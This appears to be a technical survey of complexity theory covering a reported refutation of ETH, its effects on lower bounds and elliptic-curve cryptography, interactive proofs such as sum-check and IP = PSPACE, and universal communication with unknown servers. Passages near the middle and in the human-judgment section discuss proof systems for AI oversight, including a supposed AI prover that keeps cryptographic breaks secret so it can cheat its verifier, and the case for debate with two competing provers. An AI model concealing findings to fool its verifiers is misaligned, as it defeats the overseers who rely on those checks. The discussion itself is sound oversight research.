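| Anthropic | one clause per variable | best known methods | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses |
| Majdoddin's improvement | one clause per variable | best known methods | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
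| Anthropic | any 3-SAT formula | best known methods | about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| Majdoddin's improvement | any 3-SAT formula | best known methods | about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

Even the smallest of these sizes would require a formula with more than 10⁴⁶ clauses for every atom in the universe. If someone could write that formula down, the new method would still be useless, because at the crossover both it and the old method take more than 2 to the power of 2⁴⁰⁰ steps.

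The sizes are so large because the advantage of Anthropic's algorithm grows slowly with the size of the network it builds. The algorithm converts the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair shares a string of bits, then computes a sum over all possible strings. Exhaustive search has a running-time exponent of 1 per bit. Each level of the algorithm's recursion squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent per bit by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log K). To beat the best existing methods on general 3-SAT, it has to fall to roughly one ten-thousandth, so log K must grow about 100-million-fold, which makes K astronomically large.

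Better constants would not fix this, because Majdoddin proves that the cost per bit is always at least 1/log₂ K for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's recursion. He estimates that no algorithm in that class can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A usable method would need a cost per bit that falls like a power of K, and no known construction of this type achieves that. The bound applies only to this class, so it does not rule out fast methods for 3-SAT outside it.

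### Lower bounds without a hypothesis

These results give people who solve satisfiability problems in practice no reason to change their software, but they affected theorists immediately. A theorem of the form "if ETH holds, this problem has no fast algorithm" remains true, but its condition is now false, so it gives no information about the problem. Szeider points out that this applies to every lower bound conditioned on ETH or on its stronger relative SETH. SETH is the hypothesis that no running time that saves a fixed fraction of the exponent, such as 2^(0.99n), can be achieved for every fixed clause length.

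Losing a lower bound does not by itself make a problem easy, but in some cases a faster algorithm followed. Cluster Editing is the problem of changing at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups, with all members of each group linked to one another. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that the problem can be solved in time subexponential in k, and other researchers had refuted the conjecture assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves that such an algorithm exists. The proof needed a new argument because existing translations did not carry the 3-SAT speed-up over to Cluster Editing.

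For other problems, the speed-up is too small to offset the variables added by translating the problem into a formula. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems that require the chosen nodes of a network to be connected. A natural formula for this condition uses about n log n variables. Substituting n log n for n in the new running time multiplies the exponent by log n, which more than cancels the saving of √(log n) / log log n. These problems may still have subexponential algorithms, but such algorithms do not follow from this refutation.

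Brunner and colleagues propose basing the lower bounds on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It rules out algorithms that decide satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The October algorithms do not violate it, since n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^c for every c < 1. Most of the old results survive with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, where ETH ruled out solving some problem on flat maps in 2^(o(√n)) steps, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^0.49) steps.

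Results that depended on logarithmic factors no longer follow when the Satisfiability Hypothesis replaces ETH. Suppose we have k teams of k people each and must pick one person from every team so that all those chosen are friends with one another. Trying every choice takes kᵏ steps, or 2^(k log k). ETH implies that no algorithm can substantially improve that exponent, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule out one that takes about 2ᵏ steps.

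The replacement is a weaker assumption and therefore safer, but theorists also trusted ETH for 27 years. There is some evidence that the new techniques will not break it soon. Majdoddin proves that one restricted family of these methods cannot achieve a running time of the form 2^(n^(1−c)). Brunner and colleagues still list further fallbacks in case the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails too, ending with what to study if P equals NP.

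### When cheating has to be hard

Cryptography, by contrast, relies on some computations being infeasible. A digital signature is secure only if forging one takes more computation than an attacker has. The same is true of cryptographic arguments, in which a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat. These guarantees rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. A galactic algorithm for the underlying problem would leave a deployed system as safe as before because nobody could run the attack, even if the algorithm refuted the assumption in its asymptotic form.

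The elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem provides a test case. A user picks a secret number and publishes the point obtained by adding a fixed point on the curve to itself that many times. The problem is to recover the secret from the published point. For the widely used curve P-256, the best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, describes a faster algorithm that a group in Bochum derived from the refutation of ETH in late October. For curves over a field whose prime has b bits, the algorithm takes an expected 2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4))) steps.

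With b at 256 and the hidden constant set to 1, that formula gives about 2¹⁵², which is more computation than the existing attack needs. The true figure appears to be far higher. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), 菅野 (Satoru Kanno) worked through a later version that needs no random choices. One step of that version, an exhaustive search over combinations, takes much more computation on P-256 than the existing attack. Kanno sees no reason in the published method to lower the estimate of 2¹²⁸, but does not rule out faster variants.

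Whether a security proof still applies depends on its hardness assumption. Many proofs assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new running time is far from polynomial, so it doesn't contradict that assumption. It does contradict the assumption that the elliptic-curve problem is exponentially hard, so proofs that rely on that no longer apply. Factoring was never exponentially hard, which is one reason RSA keys are thousands of bits long while elliptic-curve keys can be 256 bits.

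An assumption can also fail at the key sizes people use without any change in the asymptotic theory. In early December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but it did not describe them. According to reports collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), eight technology companies backed the advice, and British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

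Specialists disagree about what the agency's wording implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He considers RSA and the larger curve P-384 possible stopgaps, and sees no new concern about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the post-quantum systems the agency recommends. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. Earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so their appearance in the new advice need not reflect an attack. kjfriedo suggests that the Bochum algorithm and its successor may explain why the agency keeps only the larger curves P-384 and P-521, but notes that neither paper gives a concrete cost for P-256. Even if Valsorda is right, the practical break may have little to do with the published theorem.

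Guan and colleagues cite the refutation of ETH and the elliptic-curve algorithm as reasons to question whether proof systems for AI oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions. Alone, the two results are weak evidence, since neither provides a feasible way to cheat. The December disclosures make the concern more serious. The party with a motive to cheat may be an AI system of the same kind that found these algorithms, and it has no obligation to publish what it finds. Guan and colleagues avoid the problem by using a proof system that remains sound against provers with unlimited computation.

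### Which assumptions still stood

In early December 2026 the main assumptions stood as follows:

| Assumption | Standing |
|---|---|
| ETH | False |
| SETH, for clauses of fixed length | False |
| No 2^((1−ε)n) method for formulas with clauses of any length | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open |
| P ≠ NP | Open |
| Elliptic-curve logarithms take exponential time | False |
| Elliptic-curve logarithms take more than polynomial time | Open |
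| ML-KEM and ML-DSA resist practical attacks | No practical attack public |

P ≠ NP is the weakest of the assumptions about satisfiability, since each of the others implies it. Trevisan's theorem about universal search assumes only P ≠ NP, so refuting ETH would leave it intact, although ETH could then no longer help to rule out slowdowns between polynomial and exponential. Cryptography needs a much stronger assumption. P ≠ NP implies only that every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but a secure system needs randomly chosen keys to be hard to break at the specific length it uses. Some proofs that efficient learning is impossible also rely on cryptographic assumptions of this kind.

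## Interactive proofs and the cost of the honest prover

Unlike galactic algorithms, interactive proofs work on inputs of ordinary size. The verifier does little computation, but in the classic versions the honest prover has to do an infeasible amount.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. An ordinary proof is a text that a reader checks line by line. In an interactive proof, the verifier can also ask questions, choose them at random and accept a small risk of error. The definition in MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) requires the verifier to run in polynomial time but allows the prover to be inefficient. Completeness requires the honest prover to succeed with probability at least 2/3, and soundness limits every cheating prover, however powerful, to at most 1/3. Repeating the proof and taking the majority verdict can make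 both errors arbitrarily small, so the exact fractions do not matter.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gives an example with two networks. The prover claims that they are different, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks are different, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the copy holds no clue, and the prover guesses right half the time. After 20 rounds, a false claim survives with a probability of about one in a million. The verifier's choices must be random because a prover who could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance, making it an ordinary proof.

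### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol in 1989. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of 0s and 1s.

We can turn the logical formula "(x or y) and z" into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and replacing "a and b" with a × b and "a or b" with a + b − ab. This gives f(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z, which equals 1 when a true/false setting of the variables satisfies the formula and 0 when it does not. The sum of f over all eight settings is therefore the number that satisfy the formula, which is 3.

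The two parties calculate in a finite field, here the remainders after division by 11, so that 4 × 6 = 24 counts as 2. The polynomial has values at inputs such as 4 or 6, although these are not truth values, and the protocol depends on them:

1. The prover states the total and sends a polynomial g₁(x), which should be the sum of f over all settings of y and z.
2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most 1 and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the stated total. It then draws a random number r₁ from 0 to 10 and sends it.
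3. The prover sends g₂(y), which should be the sum of f(r₁, y, z) over both values of z. The verifier checks its degree and that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁), then draws r₂.
4. The prover sends g₃(z), which should be f(r₁, r₂, z). The verifier checks its degree and that g₃(0) + g₃(1) = g₂(r₂), then draws r₃.
5. The verifier computes f(r₁, r₂, r₃) itself and accepts if the result equals g₃(r₃).

The table shows an honest prover who claims the true total of 3 and a cheating one who claims 4. In both cases the verifier draws 4, 6 and 5.

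| Round | True claim: 3 | False claim: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁ = x + 1; 1 + 2 = 3; g₁(4) = 5 | g₁ = 2x + 1; 1 + 3 = 4; g₁(4) = 9 |
| 2 | g₂ = 4 − 3y; 4 + 1 = 5; g₂(6) = 8 | g₂ = 4 + y; 4 + 5 = 9; g₂(6) = 10 |
| 3 | g₃ = 8z; 0 + 8 = 8; g₃(5) = 7 | g₃ = 10z; 0 + 10 = 10; g₃(5) = 6 |
| End | f(4, 6, 5) = 7: accept | f(4, 6, 5) = 7, not 6: reject |

The cheating prover passes every check except the last. To get through round 1, it had to send 2x + 1 instead of the correct x + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at x = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, the prover could have answered honestly from then on and passed every check. In each round, the chance that the verifier draws such a point is 1 in 11.

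For a polynomial with m variables and degree at most d in each, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most m × d divided by the size of the field. In the example this bound is 3/11, or 27 per cent, and the best possible cheating strategy succeeds about 25 per cent of the time. With 1,000 variables of degree 1 and a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, the probability of error is below 10⁻³⁵.

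With three variables the verifier saves no work, but with 100 it reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates f once, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ times. The protocol gives the honest prover no such shortcut. The prover has to add up f over every setting of the other 99 variables to write down g₁, which is infeasible.

### IP = PSPACE

A prover can use sum-check to show that a formula has no satisfying setting, by proving that the total is 0. This is hard to show with an ordinary proof. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) reports that the certificates current software produces for unsatisfiable formulas can run to hundreds of terabytes.

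*Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, dates Lund and his colleagues' result on counting problems to 13 December 1989. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that a polynomial-time verifier can check by interaction exactly the claims that a machine can decide with polynomial memory.

The first player in a game can force a win if there is a move x such that for every reply y there is a move z, and so on, after which some formula is true. Deciding whether this holds is a PSPACE problem. To turn it into a polynomial, "for every y" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is an x" becomes the "or" expression applied to its values at x = 0 and x = 1. Each of these steps can double the degree, so after 100 steps the prover's messages could be far too long to read. Alexander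 Shen's simplified proof prevents this by replacing x² with x along the way, which changes nothing at 0 or 1, and uses extra rounds to check that the prover did this correctly. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can compute the best prover's chance of success by going through all possible conversations one at a time.

The verifier in Shamir's theorem is fast, but the honest prover is slow. In *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the prover's running time at no less than 2^(c · S log S) for a computation that uses S bits of memory, where c is a constant. With 1,000 bits of memory and c = 1, that is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, even if the computation itself takes only a million. Soundness still holds against any cheating prover, but completeness requires an honest prover that nobody can build, so the guarantee can't be used in practice.

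Czerner and colleagues trace this to how theorists measured computation. The theorists wanted to know what a weak verifier could check, so they did not count the prover's steps. The resulting provers typically construct the formula's whole truth table, which takes exponential time even on formulas that existing software decides quickly.

Some of the honest prover's computation is unavoidable. If the honest prover for unsatisfiability ran in polynomial time, anyone could run the prover and the verifier on one computer to decide whether any formula is satisfiable in randomised polynomial time, which almost nobody believes possible. Proving a claim is therefore at least about as hard as deciding whether it is true. The repairs that follow are meant to make proving no harder than deciding.

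### Provers that only need to decide

Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, call an interactive proof competitive if the honest prover runs in randomised polynomial time when given an oracle that decides the problem. SAT has such a proof. The prover fixes the variables one at a time, asks the oracle after each choice whether the formula is still satisfiable, and sends the verifier the resulting satisfying assignment. The hardest problems in PSPACE also have competitive proofs. Shamir's prover needs only polynomial memory, so a polynomial-time prover with an oracle for one of these problems can compute the same messages.

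Bellare and Goldwasser knew of no interactive proof of unsatisfiability in which the honest prover needs only an oracle for satisfiability. Such an oracle says only whether a satisfying setting exists, but the prover in the sum-check protocol has to report exact sums. They found the same asymmetry between proving a claim and proving its negation in a problem from number theory. A number x is a square modulo N if some y² leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. To test the claim that x is not a square, the verifier sends either r² or x × r² for a random r and asks which it sent. The prover only needs to be able to recognise squares to answer. But in every proof they knew of that x is a square, the prover had to be able to factor N.

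They also proved that some problem in NP has no competitive proof if randomised algorithms running in doubly exponential time cannot decide every problem whose solutions can be checked in that time. If this assumption is right, then for some problems, convincing someone else of the answer takes more computing power than finding it oneself, even with interaction and randomness.

Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, objects that the definition hides part of the computation, because a competitive prover may query its oracle about other inputs, which may be much harder to decide than the one in question. The objection is valid, but a more basic difficulty is that nobody can build an oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem. Competitiveness limits only the extra computation needed to prove an answer, not the computation needed to decide it.

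Czerner and colleagues answer Micali's objection with a stricter definition, which requires the prover to take at most a polynomial factor longer than a particular algorithm on every input. They built such a proof for a simplified version of the Davis–Putnam procedure, a method from the 1960s that removes a formula's variables one by one. The prover has to translate each intermediate formula into a polynomial in a way that matches the procedure's steps. The standard translations do not do this, so Czerner and colleagues devised an unusual one in which a negated variable y becomes y³. In their experiments, the interactive prover was slower than a conventional one by a nearly constant factor, while the verifier was faster by several orders of magnitude. But modern solvers are also several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, and nobody has yet found a competitive proof for the methods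 those solvers use.

### Doubly efficient proofs

When a server has carried out a computation of T steps, a client may want a proof that the answer is right. A proof is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in time polynomial in T and the verifier does much less work than the computation itself takes. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum constructed the first general proofs of this kind in 2008.

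The protocol represents the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates arranged in layers from the input at the bottom to the output at the top. The prover evaluates the circuit and announces the output. Each value in a layer is a sum over gates in the layer below, so sum-check can turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the next one down. The final claim concerns only the input, and the verifier can check it alone. The prover's work stays manageable because 20 binary variables are enough to number a million gates, so the sums run over a million terms, or some fixed power of a million, rather than every possible setting of the circuit's inputs.

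The verifier's work grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, apart from logarithmic factors. If a billion gates sit in 1,000 layers, this is a large saving. If a computation has a billion steps and each needs the result of the one before, the circuit has about a billion layers and the verifier saves nothing. The circuit must also be regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate it.

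Later work covered long sequential computations that use only polynomial memory. Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai's *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) handles running times up to about n to the power of √(log n / log log n). In June 2026, Chen and colleagues raised the limit to about n to the power of log n.

In their protocol the prover sends snapshots of the computer's memory at regular intervals, which splits one long claim into many short ones. If the long claim is false, at least one short claim is false, but a verifier that sampled a few of them would probably miss it. The prover therefore arranges the snapshots in a table, with one row for each claim it has to prove, and sends checksums of the columns. If a cheating prover's checksums are far from the correct table, many rows are wrong and a small sample finds one. If they are close to it, they commit the prover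 to a single false table, and running the protocol again on that table's shorter claims exposes the cheating.

For n = 1,000, n to the power of log n is about 2¹⁰⁰, so the remaining gap concerns computations that are too long to run anyway. The size of the polynomial factors matters more in practice. The prover in Chen et al. takes some fixed power of T steps, and even if that power were only 2, a trillion-step computation would require 10²⁴ prover steps. The 2025 construction is better in this respect because its prover takes T steps times a polynomial in the input length.

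The guarantee of a doubly efficient proof is useful only for computations that somebody can feasibly run, because the proof does not make the underlying problem easier. If the only known way to solve a problem takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, then T is 2¹⁰⁰ and the honest prover is still infeasible to run.

### Cryptographic arguments

Joe Kilian in 1992, and later Micali, gave up soundness against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. They started from the probabilistically checkable proof, a long and highly redundant version of an ordinary proof in which a verifier can detect errors by reading a few randomly chosen places. The verifier would take too long to receive this whole proof. But Micali points out that if the prover keeps the proof and only answers questions about it, a dishonest prover can make up suitable answers as it goes and never be caught.

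Kilian's remedy uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The prover fingerprints the pieces of the text, then pairs of fingerprints, then pairs of those, until only one remains, and sends it to the verifier. When the verifier asks for a piece, the prover supplies it along with the fingerprints that link it to the final one. For a text of a billion pieces, this takes about 30 fingerprints. To change an answer after the first message, a cheating prover would need two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. Such pairs always exist, because there are more possible pieces of data than fingerprints, but with a good hash function nobody can find them.

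Micali also removed the conversation. The prover uses the hash function to choose which places to reveal, producing a short text that anyone can check. Proofs of false claims exist, but they are practically impossible to find. Checking takes about a power of the logarithm of the time needed to decide the claim, and the prover's work is at most a polynomial factor more than deciding that particular claim. These bounds hold for every computation, including the long sequential ones on which the 2008 construction saves nothing.

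This repair has had the most practical use of the three. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that systems descended from Kilian's and Micali's work are already widely used, for example in digital currencies. However, soundness now rests on a hardness assumption, which a new algorithm might refute. Micali's proof avoids unproved assumptions only by modelling the hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can query. It is a further conjecture that a real hash function can replace the random one.

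### Computations that include human judgment

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier was able to compute f(4, 6, 5) because it had an explicit formula for f. Suppose instead that one step of the computation is a lawyer's judgment of whether a contract clause is fair. The lawyer can judge any clause, which a computer stores as a string of 0s and 1s. But no clause corresponds to a string that starts with 4, so the verifier cannot get the value it needs by asking the lawyer.

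Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle that all parties can query. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, so it can fail once such an oracle is added, and Chang and colleagues proved that it fails for almost every oracle. Their example asks whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of n-bit strings. A machine with polynomial memory can query all 2ⁿ strings and keep track of whether the count is odd, but a verifier can query only a small fraction of them. If n is 100 and the verifier makes a million queries, its chance of querying a given string, averaged over all strings, is less than 10⁻²⁴. Reversing the oracle's answer for any one string changes whether the count is odd. So if a prover can convince the verifier that the count is odd when it is, the same strategy will almost always still convince the verifier after one answer is reversed and the claim is false.

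In 1987 Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle relative to which interactive proofs cannot prove unsatisfiability, and for a time theorists took this as a sign that such proofs were weak. The theorems of December 1989 showed otherwise for problems without oracles. An oracle result may therefore not hold for explicit computations, but it does apply when a computation consults something whose workings nobody can write down.

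Cryptography does not solve this problem. According to Guan and colleagues, efficient verification remains impossible for arbitrary oracle computations even if the verifier only has to catch cheating provers that run efficiently. The classic theorems still hold if the verifier can also query the oracle's low-degree extension, a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on strings of 0s and 1s and is also defined at other field elements. A human judge, however, has no way to make such a query.

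Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and his colleague Simon Marshall concluded in June 2025 that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it relativizes. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write a person down as a circuit and evaluate it on field elements. Irving and Marshall recommend two competing provers because the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativizes.

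They present this as a rule of thumb. They do not define a non-relativizing result precisely and would welcome an application that broke the rule, since non-relativizing methods are often stronger. The rule also applies only where something like a person does the checking. If the judge is a small AI model, its weights are known, so the older methods apply to its verdicts, at least in principle. Relativizing is also not enough by itself, because giving all parties the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not of the machine's.

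The argument is strongest for computations in which a single human answer can change the result, as in the example of Chang and colleagues. But human judgment is not a random function, and a proof system may be able to exploit any structure it has. The published disagreement is about this possibility. Chen, Kalai and Xi accept that results must relativize but deny that this requires a second prover. They construct single-prover proofs for computations that tolerate some wrong oracle answers, and cryptographic arguments for oracles that are low-degree polynomials.

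With a low-degree oracle, the verifier needs only one query, at a random field element. Any database has a low-degree extension, so in theory the method works for questions about a large collection of documents. But the extension's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database. Unless someone the verifier trusts computes that value, the single query takes as much work as reading the whole collection.

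## Working with an unknown partner by trying every strategy

In an interactive proof, the verifier does not trust the prover but can understand it, because both know the protocol in advance. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal semantic communication I*, studied a weak user who wants answers from a powerful server but shares no language with it.

An everyday version of the problem is a computer that has to print on a new printer. Normally someone who knows both machines writes a driver. Juba and Sudan asked whether the computer could instead work out for itself how to use the printer. They began with a purely computational goal. The user, who can run only randomised polynomial-time procedures, wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, such as whether the first player can force a win in some game. The server has unlimited computing power.

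### Helpful servers

No strategy can get an answer from a server that never replies, so a theorem has to assume something about the server. Juba and Sudan call a server helpful for a problem if some efficient strategy gets the right answer from it with probability at least 2/3 on every instance, whatever messages came before. This strategy only has to exist, and the user does not know what it is.

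The condition about earlier messages is needed because the user will send a lot of nonsense before it finds the right strategy. A server that permanently stopped replying after one malformed message might suit a fluent user, but it does not count as helpful. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007), an early version of the work, gives a subtler example in which the server tosses a secret coin each round and swaps yes and no whenever it lands tails. Anyone who knew the coin tosses could recover the answers, but the user cannot.

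### The universal user

A universal user gets the right answer from every helpful server. For a PSPACE-complete problem, one to which all others in PSPACE reduce, it works like this:

1. Choose a strategy from a list of all programs, a time limit, and a guess at the answer, yes or no.
2. Begin an interactive proof that the guess is right, taking the verifier's part.
3. Whenever the verifier has a question for the prover, translate it into an instance of the original problem, and use the chosen strategy to put that instance to the server.
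4. Repeat the proof many times. If the verifier accepts in most of the repetitions, output the guess and stop. Otherwise go on to the next choice.

Step 3 is possible because the honest prover in Shamir's proof can compute its replies with an oracle for any PSPACE-complete problem. Here the strategy and the server together act as that oracle. When the user reaches a strategy that suits the server, the prover's replies are correct and the verifier accepts the right answer.

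This is Levin's search with an interactive proof as the checker. Levin's original version required solutions that a computer could read and check, but an interactive proof lets the user check answers whose full justification would be too long to write down.

Wrong strategies do no harm because soundness holds against every prover, including a server whose replies the user misreads. If a strategy takes the server's yes for no, for example, the verifier receives wrong replies, but it will still almost certainly reject a false answer. If the verifier accepts a proof from a mistaken strategy, the answer is almost certainly right anyway.

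Small risks of error could add up over many attempts, so the user repeats each proof often enough to keep the total risk negligible. With an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per attempt, a million attempts carry a total risk below 2⁻⁸⁰. The user also solves the problem by exhaustive computation in parallel, which limits the number of attempts and guarantees an answer eventually. With an unhelpful server, the user may therefore need exponential time, but has almost no chance of giving a wrong answer.

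The user can achieve its goal without learning the server's language in the ordinary sense. Juba and Sudan imagine two speakers who attach opposite meanings to "left" and "right", and also to "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise". Their conversation might make perfect sense to both. If the user's goal does not depend on the difference, the user cannot detect the difference and does not need to.

### Why nothing outside PSPACE works

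Conversely, no universal user exists for a problem outside PSPACE. Sudan (2009) sketches the reason in *Universal Semantic Communication*. Suppose the server always replies in whatever way ends the conversation soonest. A machine with polynomial memory can compute these replies, simulate the conversation and find the user's final answer. If that answer were always right, the machine would solve the problem, so the problem would be in PSPACE.

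Such a server can still be helpful if it gives true answers to anyone who begins each message with a code that this user does not send, and treats everyone else as described. Sudan warns that the argument forces only finitely many mistakes, but a universal user is not allowed even one instance on which it usually fails.

A user who understood and trusted an all-powerful server could ask it anything, including questions that no computer can decide. A user who trusts the server but does not understand it can learn only the answers to problems in PSPACE, the same limit that mistrust imposes in interactive proofs.

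For problems in PSPACE that are not PSPACE-complete, Juba and Sudan (2011) report in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* that a universal user exists if and only if both the problem and its negation have competitive interactive proofs. In such proofs, the honest prover needs only the ability to decide the problem. Searching for a strategy gives the user only that ability. For satisfiability, the condition requires the kind of proof of unsatisfiability that Bellare and Goldwasser looked for and could not find.

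Sudan's own list of criticisms includes "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" Nobody can build one, so the guarantee depends on an infeasible honest party, as the classic interactive proofs do. The early version of the work also considers a server that solves only a fraction of the instances, perhaps through accumulated experience, and backs up its answers with evidence the user can check. This avoids the infeasible server, but the user must still search for two programs, one that translates its questions and another that translates the server's replies.

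### Goals, referees and sensing

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) dropped the assumption that the server is more computationally powerful than the user. For example, a computer uses a printer to put ink on paper, even though the printer can't compute anything the computer can't.

The model adds a third party, the world, which exchanges messages with both the user and the server. A referee decides from the successive states of the world whether the user has succeeded. A goal consists of the referee and the ways the world may behave. Because the referee judges the state of the world, the goal stays the same whatever language the user and server use with each other.

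The sequence σ = σ₁, σ₂, … lists the state of the whole system in each round. The referee gives R(σ) = 1 for success and R(σ) = 0 for failure. Goldreich and colleagues focus on goals for which the referee can also give a provisional verdict of success, failure or undecided in each round. An endless run succeeds if the referee gives only finitely many failure verdicts and never stays undecided forever. A computer that spoils a few pages at the start but prints correctly from then on therefore succeeds.

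Suppose the world gives the user bits to print, one at a time. One printer prints the bit it receives and another prints the opposite bit. Each printer is helpful, because some user strategy works with it. But no single strategy works with both if the user never learns what was printed. If the world reports whether the last bit was printed correctly, the user can start by assuming it has the first printer and switch strategies after an error.

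Sensing is a test by which the user can tell, from what it sees, whether its current strategy is working. Formally, it is a function U′ that the user computes from its own part of the state, with U′(σₜ) = 1 for a good sign in round t and 0 for a bad one. A useful test has two properties:

- Safety: if the run fails, the user keeps getting bad signs.
- Viability: with a suitable server, the bad signs eventually stop.

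Goldreich and colleagues define both for a strategy U paired with a server S. In the table, the conditions for an endless goal must hold with probability 1. For a one-off goal, t is the round in which the user stops, and μ is a probability that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the task's size.

| Property | Endless goal | One-off goal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | If R(σ) = 0, then U′(σₜ) = 0 for infinitely many t | Pr[R(σₜ) = 0 and U′(σₜ) = 1] ≤ μ |
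| Viable | U′(σₜ) = 0 for only finitely many t | Pr[U′(σₜ) = 1] ≥ 1 − μ |

A useful test must be both safe and viable, because a test that always gives a bad sign is safe and one that always gives a good sign is viable. In Juba and Sudan's original problem, the test is the verifier's verdict, which is safe because of soundness and viable because of completeness.

The general theorem gives conditions under which a single universal strategy achieves the goal with every server in a class. For each server, some strategy on a list must have a test that is viable with that server and safe with every server in the class, and there must be a known limit on how long a viable test may take to settle down. The universal strategy tries the listed strategies in order, ignoring bad signs during a grace period for each one and moving on at the first bad sign after that. Viability ensures that the user never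 abandons the right strategy after reaching it, and safety ensures that the user cannot get stuck with a failing one. If a viable test can occasionally give a false alarm, the user goes through the list repeatedly so that the right strategy gets more chances.

A universal user needs sensing for one-off goals because it has to decide when to stop, and that decision is itself a safe and viable test. Some endless goals can be achieved without sensing. Suppose each session requires only that the right message reach the world at some point, with no penalty for wrong messages. The user can then try the first strategy in session 1, the first two in session 2, and so on. If some strategy on the list succeeds in all but a fixed number of sessions, the user will, from some point on, succeed in every session without any feedback. Few goals allow this many wrong messages. A printer that produced a document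 in every possible format would meet the requirement, but few people would accept it because most of the output would be gibberish.

Goldreich and colleagues also prove that, if the class contains all helpful servers, a test that detects failure within a bounded time must be about as safe with hostile servers as with helpful ones. For any hostile server, one can build another that behaves identically towards this user but helps anyone who puts a long enough prefix before each message. The new server counts as helpful, so the test must be safe with it, and therefore with the hostile server too. A user who assumes only that the server is helpful to somebody must therefore check its work about as carefully as a hostile server's.

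### The enumeration bottleneck

Juba and Sudan's universal user runs in polynomial time with any fixed helpful server, but the polynomial depends on the server. Part of this dependence comes from the enumeration bottleneck, the exponential time it takes to find the right strategy by trying all strategies in order.

The order of the list greatly affects the running time, because in each phase of the simplest version, every strategy gets half as much time as the one before it. There are about 2,000 strategies of 10 bits or fewer, so if the right one is near the end of that group, the search is slower by a factor of around 2²⁰⁰⁰. Dividing the time more evenly lowers the bound to about 2⁴ˡ × n⁴ᵏ × p(n) steps, where the right strategy is l bits long and takes nᵏ steps, and p is a fixed polynomial. For 10 bits, 2⁴ˡ is about a trillion.

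If someone who knew both parties told the user the right strategy, the running time would grow only polynomially with the strategy's length. Juba and Sudan show that a universal user cannot generally do this well alone. They take any helpful server and add an m-bit password, so that it answers only messages that begin with the password and returns an empty reply to everything else. The server is still helpful, because a strategy with the password written in works as well as before and is only about m bits longer.

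Suppose some universal user took only n² × 2^(√m) steps on instances of size n, where m is the password length in bits. Let m be (log₂ n)², so that 2^(√m) equals n and the user takes n³ steps. For n = 1,024, the user takes about a billion steps and the password has 100 bits. The user can try at most about a billion of the roughly 10³⁰ possible passwords, so its chance of finding a randomly chosen one is below 10⁻²¹. It almost certainly receives only empty replies, yet it must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3.

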